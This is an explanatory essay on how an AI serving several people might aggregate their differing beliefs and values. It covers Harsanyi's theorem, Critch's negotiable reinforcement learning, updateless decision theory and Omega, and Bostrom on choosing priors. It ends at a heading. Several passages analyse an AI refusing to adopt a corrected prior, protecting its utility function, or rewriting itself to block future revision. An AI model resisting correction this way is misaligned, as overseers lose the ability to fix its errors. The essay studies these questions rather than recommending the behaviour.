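Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which would kill him, at −5. Each believes that his chance of winning is at least 85%. At exactly 85%, fighting is worth

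0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10

to each of them, so both prefer it to backing down. But whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4.

Suppose an AI serves both men and could stop the duel by hiding the pistols. If it applied policy alignment to each man separately, it would leave the pistols alone, since each man wants to fight given his own probabilities and utilities. But they cannot both be right, because the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 1.7. Fighting is worthwhile only for a man whose chance of winning is above 5/6, so if they agreed on their chances, at most one of them would want to fight.

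### Adding up utilities and beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to tell such an AI what to do. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility, that whoever chooses for the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

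U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that AI researchers often cite Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI should aggregate people's preferences, and notes in a footnote that the theorem requires common beliefs. The theorem is about lotteries with known probabilities, so it doesn't cover the duel.

An obvious way to choose for a group is to combine its members' beliefs into a group belief and their utilities into a group utility, then maximize expected utility. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) adds two conditions. The group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and its choices must be Pareto optimal, which rules out an option if everyone prefers another. The paper proves that the only way to combine beliefs under these conditions is to adopt one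 member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, proved a related result in 1995 for agents who obey Savage's axioms. When a group's members have different beliefs, the group essentially cannot respect every unanimous preference unless one member dictates the group's preferences (Baccelli and Pivato, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, 2020).

The duel shows how the conflict arises. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the first man wins, and let *a* and *b* be the weights it gives to the two men's utilities. It scores the duel at

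*a*(6*p* − 5) + *b*(1 − 6*p*).

If *p* is between 1/6 and 5/6, both terms are negative and the AI prefers no duel. To approve the duel, it has to side with one man about who will win. If it adopts the first man's 0.85, the score is 0.1*a* − 4.1*b*, so it must also give his utility more than 41 times the weight of his opponent's. The men would agree to other gambles too, and no compromise of this kind approves all of them.

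Such agreements are very common. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows that under Savage's axioms, any difference in probabilities will produce them, as long as the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose two people both want the car they share, and one gives rain a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.55. The probability that it rains and a fair ten-sided die doesn't land on 10 is then 0.54 for the first person and 0.495 for the second. Suppose the first person gets the car if this happens and the second gets it otherwise. Both prefer this arrangement to its reverse, because each thinks they are more likely than not to get the car.

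Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights, the AI gives each man a 0.5 chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to each, and the AI prefers no duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that someone should stop it.

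Averaging beliefs and utilities separately can also overrule people when it is much less clear that they are wrong. Suppose two people share the balcony with the insects, one with a probability of 0.2 and a weight of 6, the other with a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 2. Each then values sparing the insects at 1.2. If each values spraying at 1.4, both want to spray. An AI that averages their probabilities and weights separately gets 0.4 and 4, so it values sparing the insects at 1.6 and refuses to spray. If it had instead multiplied each person's probability by their own weight, it would have got 1.2 for both and sprayed.

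### Mistakes and tastes

Mongin calls an agreement spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end their old way of life and looks forward to that. The other group expects only a little more convenience and wants the old way of life to continue. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to pay for the bridge, because their preferences matter only through the reasons behind them, and those reasons conflict. The agreement also gives the organization no reason to refuse.

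This argument assumes that a difference in probability is a disagreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades to show why that matters. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the opposite preference, so they trade a banana for an apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't.

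The same equations describe both trades, but 2/3 and 1/3 are tastes for fruit in one and probabilities in the other. Gilboa and colleagues consider the fruit trade plainly good because "tastes cannot be wrong", whereas Ann and Bill cannot both have the right probability. They propose respecting an agreement only if everyone would still want it under some single shared belief. The oil bet and the duel fail this test, but an investment deal between Agnes and Barry passes. Agnes gives her new company a 0.9 chance of success, and Barry, an investor, gives it 0.3. He puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. His expected gain is $0.8 million at his own probability and would be higher at hers.

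Gilboa and colleagues say they treat probabilities and utilities as different kinds of thing. On Dai's caring interpretation, Ann's 2/3 would measure how much she cares about worlds with expensive oil. The oil bet would then be like the fruit trade, because each person would get money in the worlds they care about more. Nobody would have made a mistake that could justify cancelling the bet.

The same applies to the duel. If the men's priors are beliefs, at least one man is overconfident, and the AI can discount their agreement for that reason. If their priors are values, it needs another reason to hide the pistols. It might point to the men's families, or say that the duel does more harm than good in every world, since the total is −4 whoever wins. But that total requires putting the two men's utilities on one scale and counting a man's death in full even in worlds he gives little weight.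 By the men's own weights, the duel is worth 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Someone could reasonably insist on counting the death in full, but they would be making a moral argument against the men's values rather than correcting their forecasts.

The belief reading is more natural for the duel, because a man's 85% is largely an opinion of his own aim, and an hour of target practice could change it. The caring reading is more plausible for the two people on the balcony, because no observation could show that either is mistaken about the insects.

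### Sharing what people know

People's probabilities may also differ because they have seen different things, and then an average can be badly wrong even when everyone agrees. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, the chance that the other person also drew one. If both drew white balls, the average of their answers is 10%, even though the number of white balls drawn is even.

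If both say 10%, the average is also 10%. But each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the observer should conclude that there were two white balls and that the number is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted rule of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. The rule may require a group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. In the urn case, both people put the probability of an even number at 10% and would bet against it, so the rule requires an AI acting for them to take a bet that is certain to lose. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, so society must decide which beliefs are reasonable.

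An AI serving several people should help them share information before it attributes their disagreements to different priors. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a later result by Scott Aaronson that they can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), where ε is the gap they will tolerate and δ is the chance that they end up further apart than that. The number doesn't depend on how many possible worlds there are. But the paper drops the assumption of a common prior, because we can't assume an AI shares one with every person on every task. If their priors differ, people may still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

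Some recent methods for AI don't separate beliefs from values. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) assumes that everyone shares one model of how actions change the world, but it lets each person's reward function include subjective beliefs as well as values. It then adapts voting rules to choose among policies. The two people on the balcony would both have a reward of 1.2 for sparing the insects, and the method would give no reason to overrule them. But that number doesn't show how either person's preference should change if they learned more about insects.

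*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys other methods that keep disagreement visible. One typical method sorts the people who rate an AI's answers into groups and learns a separate reward function for each group, while others learn one for each user. These methods can stop a majority's taste from replacing everyone else's, but a learned reward may still mix what a rater wants with what the rater thinks is true. Some people may lack a definite prior, but allowing each person several priors does not solve the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting individual tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors.

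### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, treated the problem as a negotiation in which two people or nations decide whether to build one machine together or compete with separate ones. They have different priors and utilities, and each knows what the other believes. Critch asked which policies for the machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy looks better to both of them by their own priors.

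If the machine can choose between policies at random, these are the policies that maximize

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation by the first person's prior and E₂ by the second's. As with the woman and her barometer, this sum has a separate part for each thing that the machine might observe. For an observation *o*, the part is

w₁P₁(*o*)E₁[U₁ | *o*] + w₂P₂(*o*)E₂[U₂ | *o*].

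After seeing *o*, the machine should act as if it had multiplied each person's weight by the probability that person gave to *o*. If the two people have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice gave the machine's first observation a probability of 0.9, and Bob gave it 0.3. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 3 to 1 in Alice's favour. A second observation with the same probabilities would make the ratio 9 to 1. If the machine had first observed the opposite outcome, the weights would have been 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 1 to 7.

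Alice and Bob both have reason to like this arrangement in advance. Alice's prior gives her an expected weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 69%. Bob's prior gives him an expected weight of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also about 69%.

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

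| What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Always splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Always gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Gives it to Alice if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights cannot follow the last policy, and that any policy it can follow is worse for at least one of the people it serves. He compares his machine to a device for settling bets.

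The bet has the same structure as the duel. Splitting the cake yields a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person yields 30. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if she thinks the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3, so no shared belief would make both want it. The bet therefore fails the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed. A machine that used Critch's formula with equal weights would allow the duel.

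Critch also notes that the machine behaves like a single agent with a prior over two packages of beliefs and values. Either the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is correct, or the world works as Bob believes and his is correct. When the machine updates on what it observes, it becomes more confident in a whole package, including the values. Critch calls this a bit unnatural, but suggests that something similar may happen when people feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world.

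The weights change only when the two people predict different observations. If Alice and Bob disagree only about whether insects suffer, nothing the machine observes will change their starting weights, which will therefore permanently determine how it acts on that question. Critch's theorem doesn't specify what the starting weights should be. Even a machine that ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal, though he would have no reason to help build it. Critch also notes that in a real negotiation, either person may gain by misreporting their beliefs, and Bob may have seen things that Alice hasn't, in which case she should learn from his beliefs before betting against them.

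Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple version of the machine and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. When moves did always work, the machine headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success was 1.25 (1/0.8) times as probable under the first person's beliefs as under the second's, so eight successes multiplied the first person's weight relative to the second's by about 6.

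When the lake was slippery, the machine slipped on its first move, and the person who had ruled this out immediately and permanently lost all influence. Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing person would still expect at each stage, and in the run without slips, this estimate fell sharply once the machine turned. They point out that someone in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The test shows that the weights shift as the theorem requires, but it used one small grid and no human participants, so it can't show whether people would accept the result.

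### Whether the loser has a complaint

Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, describes the machine as favouring the preferences of whoever's beliefs were more accurate. On the ordinary view of probability, Bob made a bet on terms he liked and lost. He can't complain that the machine broke the agreement, but he can complain that being wrong about a cake's colour is a poor reason to get none, since he needs it as much as he did before.

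That complaint is stronger when the machine controls something more important than a cake. A government that worked this way would gradually stop serving citizens who forecast badly, including those who had never had access to good information. Fixed weights would protect these citizens, but by their own priors they would have expected to do better with shifting weights. Their earlier consent should count only if an agreement based on conflicting beliefs can bind the person who turns out to be wrong, and Mongin's argument is a reason to doubt that it can.

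On the caring interpretation, Bob's 0.3 means that he cared less than Alice about the worlds in which the machine would see what it saw. He gave up influence in those worlds in return for seven eighths of the weight in the worlds he cared about more, and if all possible worlds are real, he has that influence in them now. His lower weight here is therefore not a penalty for an inaccurate prior. He might still object to the starting weights. Everyone's prior adds up to 1, so equal starting weights give Alice and Bob the same total amount of concern to spread over the possible worlds, and someone would have to argue that this is fair.

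Bob may also stop caring about the other worlds. If he is updateless, he has no reason to withdraw, but if he updates, he is left with a machine that gives Alice three times as much weight as it gives him.

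## An updateless agent that keeps a mistaken prior

An updateless Bob would keep his bargain with Alice, but the same steadiness is a weakness if his original weights were wrong. An agent that updates can often recover from a poor prior, because it lowers the weight of worlds that fit the evidence badly. An updateless agent keeps using its original weights in cases like Nesov's counterfactual mugging, where acts in one world affect another.

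Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mugging in which Omega's coin may be loaded. The agent's prior treats every degree of bias as equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands on one side, and if it lands on the other, pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of being asked for the $10 is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay.

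Now suppose the prior is wrong, and each of Omega's coins lands on the losing side 95% of the time. In the first version, the agent will learn this from enough practice tosses and refuse to pay. In the second, it pays no matter what tosses it sees, and loses an average of 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50 per game.

### Free evidence and a new prior

An AI chooses the crop for a valley whose climate will turn out wet or dry. Its prior gives a wet climate a probability of 0.9, and someone proposes changing this to 0.2.

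| Crop | Utility if wet | Utility if dry | Score at 0.9 | Score at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Wheat | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The AI would welcome a free and perfectly reliable forecast. It could plant rice after a wet forecast and wheat after a dry one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, compared with 9 for planting rice without a forecast. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that rational agents should expect to do at least as well with more information under a broad range of conditions. Exceptions include cases where the agent's act affects which state of the world it is in.

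The new prior comes with no evidence. If the AI adopts the new prior, it will plant wheat, which is worth only 4.4 by its present weights. It therefore expects the change to lose 4.6, though by the new weights it would gain 5.2. The AI can judge the proposal only by its current prior, so it refuses. Here the refusal may do little lasting harm, because a few dry years would lead either kind of agent to plant wheat. In the second version of Omega's game, evidence won't correct the updateless agent, so a new prior is the only remedy.

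An agent has the same kind of reason to protect its utility function, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. In the valley, the loss is also the same size. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 has the same effect as keeping the old prior and multiplying all utilities by 2/9 in the wet world and by 8 in the dry one. Rice then scores 2 and wheat 7.2, so the AI switches to wheat and loses 4.6 by its original standards. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gains nothing by either blocking or encouraging a change in its values. Designers could try to make an AI equally indifferent to changes in its prior, but it would then have no reason to look for a better prior.

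The AI could still defer to a climatologist, as a person defers to a psychiatrist, if it already considers her trustworthy under its prior. But it would then be treating her opinion as ordinary evidence. Demski adds that the AI would have to consider in advance every set of beliefs she might hold, each of which could be as large as its own. Carr (2019) argues in *A modesty proposal* that theories that derive the rules of belief from the pursuit of accuracy face a serious challenge in even allowing for uncertainty about which priors are rational.

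### Paying Omega every week

In 2024 Demski gave people who already accept paying Omega a reason to hesitate. The coin has landed tails and the agent has paid its $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 over the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay on tails.

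Under the prior, each week's payment has an expected value of $4,950, as in the original case. The argument for paying is as good in the first week as in the hundredth, by which time the agent has given away $10,000. An updateless agent that can afford the payments and values every dollar equally never stops paying.

Demski expects many people to feel increasingly foolish as the weeks pass, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Dai, one of his readers, did not object to how UDT handles the repeated game. Another reader thought the game was no different from a single request for a recurring payment. A third would pay if Omega used a coin but probably not if it used pi, because a world with a different digit would contradict other things we know. Demski later said that the story seems to persuade only people who already share his doubt.

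The agent knows from the start that the coin landed tails, and it learns nothing new about the coin between the first week and the hundredth. So if it ought to stop, the reason can't be something it has discovered about the coin. An agent whose concern for the heads world faded by 5% a week would stop after about 90 weeks, when its concern had fallen below a hundredth of its original strength, but it would stop because what it cares about had changed.

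Demski also sketches a way to stop early that treats the two worlds as parties to a negotiation. Suppose the agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, as in the mathematician John Nash's standard theory of bargaining, rather than its average wealth.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Average | Product |
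|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest with five payments, and the product is highest with two. But the calculation assumes that without a deal, the agent would end up with nothing in both worlds. Paying can only make the agent poorer in the tails world, so if it could keep its $500 there without a deal, there would be no deal. Demski admits that the argument is loose.

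### Worlds that reward updating

His stronger argument concerns how an agent could come to face Omega with the right prior. People who describe the puzzle assume that the agent's prior matches the story. A real agent would have to learn that Omega is honest and good at predicting, which requires a broad prior that also gives some weight to very strange worlds.

One of these might be Lizard World, whose inhabitants, like No-mega, reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. An agent that updates would have this policy. Suppose the prior gives Earth and Lizard World equal weight. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward is $20,000, a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, so the updateless agent refuses. Even if Lizard World had a weight of only 1%, a reward of about $490,000 would be enough to make the agent refuse.

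Dai objected that updating agents have a similar problem. Such an agent might believe in a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but thought the problem is much worse for updateless agents. Evidence can lower the probability an updating agent gives to the god, and people can also train the agent to have more sensible expectations. An updateless agent keeps giving Lizard World its original weight, no matter how clearly it sees that it is somewhere else.

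Another reader pointed out that other worlds might punish updating, and that the two kinds of world could cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger. He still doubted that everything would cancel, and expected that in many situations the agent's actions would depend more on other possible worlds than on what it knows about its own.

He considers two repairs. Designers could choose a prior that limits how much one world can depend on what the agent does in another. Alternatively, the agent could update after a delay. For example, after *t* years it might act on the beliefs it had after *t*/2 years. If Omega tossed its coin in year 10, the agent would pay until year 20 and then stop. Lizard World would likewise stop influencing the agent's choices after a delay.

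Demski does not claim that rationality requires such a delay, and he raises an objection to each repair. If reality doesn't limit the connections between worlds, an agent with a limited prior is deluded. An agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent that update.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that an agent that chooses its whole policy by UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof assumes that the agent's success depends on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. The result doesn't protect against a mistaken prior, because the agent uses that prior to judge whether rewriting itself would help. An agent that refuses Omega for the lizards' sake would therefore not strictly prefer to rewrite itself. They also warn that a machine with limited computing power starts with a "terrible" prior, because its beliefs can be almost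 anything before it has had time to think.

### Letting the agent revise its prior

The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise that lets an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating. The idea comes from an essay of the same name by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin (2023), who were concerned about agents that commit to a policy before thinking of every relevant possibility.

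One example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. One driver's payoff is -10 if they crash, -1 if she swerves and her opponent doesn't, and 0 if she drives on and he swerves. He predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she will drive on whatever he does, his best response is to swerve, so she commits to driving on. She then sees him drive straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are crazy and never swerve.

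A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability *c* it should have given to crazy opponents at the start, and follows the policy that is best by this revised prior. Always driving on is worth −10*c*, and swerving if the opponent drives on is worth −1, so the agent swerves if *c* is above 1/10. If *c* is 0.05, it drives on and crashes. By then it can tell that the opponent must be crazy, and an agent that updated on this would swerve.

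A sane opponent can exploit this. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can drive on to make her think of them. She then loses 1, where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They think following that policy matters more. A commenter on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because it is now counting opponents that it had overlooked.

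Macé and colleagues do not say how to set the revised prior. One popular rule preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses. If two hypotheses had weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a new one gets 0.2, the old weights fall to 0.6 and 0.2. The rule doesn't determine how much weight the new hypothesis gets, and critics argue that thinking of a new possibility can change the ratios between the old ones.

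Demski would also let an agent revise the weights of hypotheses it had already considered. He imagines designers who have found the correct utility function and want to install the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the AI gave both candidates equal weight forever, the result might be catastrophic according to the correct one. The designers would want the AI to find out which was correct and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

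One reader doubted that the AI would need to change its prior. Suppose it can open one of two envelopes. One contains $100, the other costs it $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. Calculating first and then opening the right envelope earns $100, opening one at random loses $4,950 on average, and opening neither earns nothing. An updateless AI with enough time will therefore calculate first. It could learn people's values or their prior in the same way, by following a policy that depends on what it finds out.

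### Nosy neighbours

Whether this works depends on whether the possible values cover what happens in other worlds. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can find out which they value within three seconds of being switched on.

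| Policy | Score if each set of values concerns only its own world | Score if each concerns both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, an updateless AI learns what people want and provides it, but in the second, it makes rainbows everywhere. Even after learning that people value puppies, it makes none, because under its prior, rainbows in their world are worth too much to the people in the other world, who value rainbows. Demski credits the discovery of this problem to a researcher who posts as Diffractor, who called such values nosy neighbours.

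The AI can give up on learning even if only the rainbow values are nosy. Suppose a rainbow in the puppy world counts for a fraction *k* of one in the rainbow world. Always making rainbows then scores 50(1 + *k*), while making what people value scores 95, so the AI gives up on learning if *k* is above 0.9. If a world full of puppies were worth only 20, any *k* above 0.2 would be enough. The AI can therefore neglect values that concern only their own world, even in that world, in favor of values that are easier to satisfy and extend to other worlds.

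Nosy values are not obviously irrational. Someone who thinks torture is wrong may hope that attempts at it fail even in a world whose people have decided it is right. The AI can't act in another possible world, but its own world may contain information about that one, such as a detailed simulation. A utility function can depend on this information. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he is reluctant to give nosy values a probability of zero.

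One commenter thought the AI should always make rainbows, because they are easier to make and, if neither set of values distinguishes between the worlds, the AI has no reason to find out which world it is in. Demski agreed that this would be right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies best described what people want. But if the even odds express doubt about people's true values, he wants some guarantee that the AI will serve those values. He accepted that calculating expected utility with the original odds doesn't support this requirement.

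His remedy is to treat the possible values as parties to a negotiation, with what an updating AI would do as the fallback. The AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. Here the fallback is to make what people value. The puppy side would lose 90 if the AI always made rainbows, so the AI can't choose that policy. No other policy would benefit both sides, so the AI follows the fallback. If puppies were easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, both sides could gain from a policy of making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world.

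An AI that follows this rule acts as if it had a different prior. In this example, with weights of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, the policy of making what people value scores as well as any other. Demski calls weights of this kind "fair" and calls the original even odds "honest". The AI chooses the fair weights over its best estimate for a moral reason, which is to keep either side from losing everything. It has no new evidence that people prefer puppies.

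The method fails when one possible set of values is the exact opposite of another. Nothing can benefit both, so the product of gains is never above zero. If the range of possibilities is broad enough, every set of values in it will have an opposite. Demski suggests limiting the negotiation to a coalition that almost certainly includes human values, but he does not say how to choose that coalition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* observes that researchers have paid far less attention to uncertainty about values than to uncertainty about facts.

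### Correcting an error or changing a value

On the ordinary view, an agent that gives Lizard World a weight of one half has misjudged how plausible it is, and replacing its prior corrects the error. On Dai's caring interpretation, the agent cares as much about Lizard World as about Earth, and replacing its prior changes its values. The agent will resist the replacement in either case, because it uses its current weights to judge the replacement and expects a loss, so its resistance isn't evidence for either view.

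Whether a prior represents belief or concern often doesn't matter for an AI that is supposed to serve people. Suppose people give Lizard World one chance in a billion, but the designers entered one half by mistake. Either way, the AI has the wrong number, and replacing it gives people what they wanted.

Whether the prior consists of beliefs or values matters more when the AI has copied people's prior correctly and they later change their minds. If they have found a flaw in their reasoning or thought of a new possibility, they will probably want the AI to follow them in either case. But their concern for some worlds might simply fade, for example after 90 weeks of paying Omega. If their old weights were only beliefs about which world is real, their earlier selves have no separate interest for the AI to protect. If the weights were values, an AI that followed the change would abandon something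 people once wanted it to protect even after their attention had moved elsewhere.

Macé and colleagues do not settle whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT". He suggests storing the prior as part of the agent's current state, where it could change along with the agent's other beliefs. He also suggests that how far an agent updates should depend on its moral uncertainty, ranging from fully updateless if it is certain what it should care about to fully updating if its doubts are as fine-grained as possible. On this proposal, an AI with serious doubts about whether the heads world deserves its concern would have a reason to stop paying Omega.

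Macé and colleagues point out that an open-minded agent, which can revise its prior, might choose to become closed-minded if it expects further revision to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Designers who want the prior to stay open to revision would therefore also have to prevent the agent from making that choice.

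## Leaving the choice of prior to the AI system

Designers who can't settle on a prior could ask the AI to find one. In his 2018 comment on *Policy Alignment*, Dai said that whether he would want this depends on what probabilities are. If they are objective, such as a measure of how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior and act on it. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn and use his own prior.

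He also described a harder case. He was so confused about what his prior should be that it might contain nothing "real" that he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically.

The result for the woman with the insects on her balcony differs in each case. Suppose she gives their suffering a weight of 6 and the burden of sparing them a weight of 1, and the AI concludes that worlds where insects suffer make up 0.05 of all reality.

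| What the weights measure | Weight on worlds where insects suffer | Value of sparing them | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How real each world is | 0.05, which the AI discovers | 0.3 | Sprays |
| How much she cares about each world | 0.2, which the AI learns from her | 1.2 | Spares them |
| How much she cares, but she has no settled view | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Depends on a further rule |

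Dai's condition leaves out the possibility that probabilities are beliefs about which world is real, but reason permits several priors. The AI would then have no uniquely correct prior to find, and the woman's 0.2 would not measure how much she cares. She would still have the ordinary reason to want the AI to use her own prior, which is that she expects better results from it.

Demski replied to Dai that a person's prior can include the person's confusion. If Dai expects some philosophical arguments to change his mind, an AI that plans by his prior may spend a lot of computing power looking for them. Suppose the woman thinks that a year of study is equally likely to lower her probability from 0.2 to 0.05 or raise it to 0.35. Sparing the insects now gains her 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2. If the AI does the study first, it will spray if her probability falls, which gains her nothing, and spare the insects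 if it rises, which gains her 0.35 × 6 − 1 = 1.1. The average gain is 0.55, so by her own prior the study is worth up to 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 to her.

This works only if she has sensible expectations about arguments she hasn't heard, and Demski was not confident that anyone does. He was unsure whether a person's prior contains anything worth locking in forever, and had the same doubt about algorithms that keep revising their probabilities for mathematical statements as they calculate.

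### Describing the right prior instead of writing it down

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses four things that designers of a superintelligent system must choose: its goals, its decision theory, its epistemology, and whether people review its plans before it acts. For a Bayesian system, the epistemology is mainly the prior.

Bostrom worries about a prior that works well enough to make a system competent, and therefore potentially dangerous, but fails on one matter of great importance. If the prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe, for instance, no astronomical evidence will convince the system that the universe is infinite. The prior could also rule out moral facts, or minds that are not purely physical. Nineteenth-century physicists listing all the possible worlds would probably have left out the curved space that Einstein's theory later needed,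 and Bostrom suspects that we are overlooking possibilities too.

Bostrom therefore considers describing the right choice and letting the system work out what fits the description. For decision theory, designers could tell the system to use whichever theory they would have wanted after long thought. It would need an interim theory to guide the search, and might do something irreversible before the search ended. He suggests starting with a simple, dependable way of deciding that ignores exotic considerations and is replaced by a better one when certain conditions hold. Nobody knows yet how to build this. He says an indirectly specified prior would raise many of the same problems, though he is more hopeful about priors because a large amount of evidence tends to remove moderate differences between them.

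He wants a system that shares our fundamental principles of reasoning and revises everything else as it learns. Such a system could correct people's mistakes about physics without reasoning in a way they would reject. But someone has to decide which principles are fundamental. The woman's 0.2 may be a prejudice she picked up in childhood, which the system should replace, or it may follow from her view of how to reason about other minds, in which case the system should keep it.

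Bostrom also suggests that before switching on a powerful system, people could ask a separate question-answering AI what the system would do, and scrap the design if they disliked the answer. This preview could reveal a prior that leads to a visibly terrible outcome, but not a mistake that the question-answering AI shares. If both systems assign zero probability to insects having feelings, the preview will leave insects out and describe the future as free of suffering, even if insects would suffer in it.

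### What people would want if they knew more

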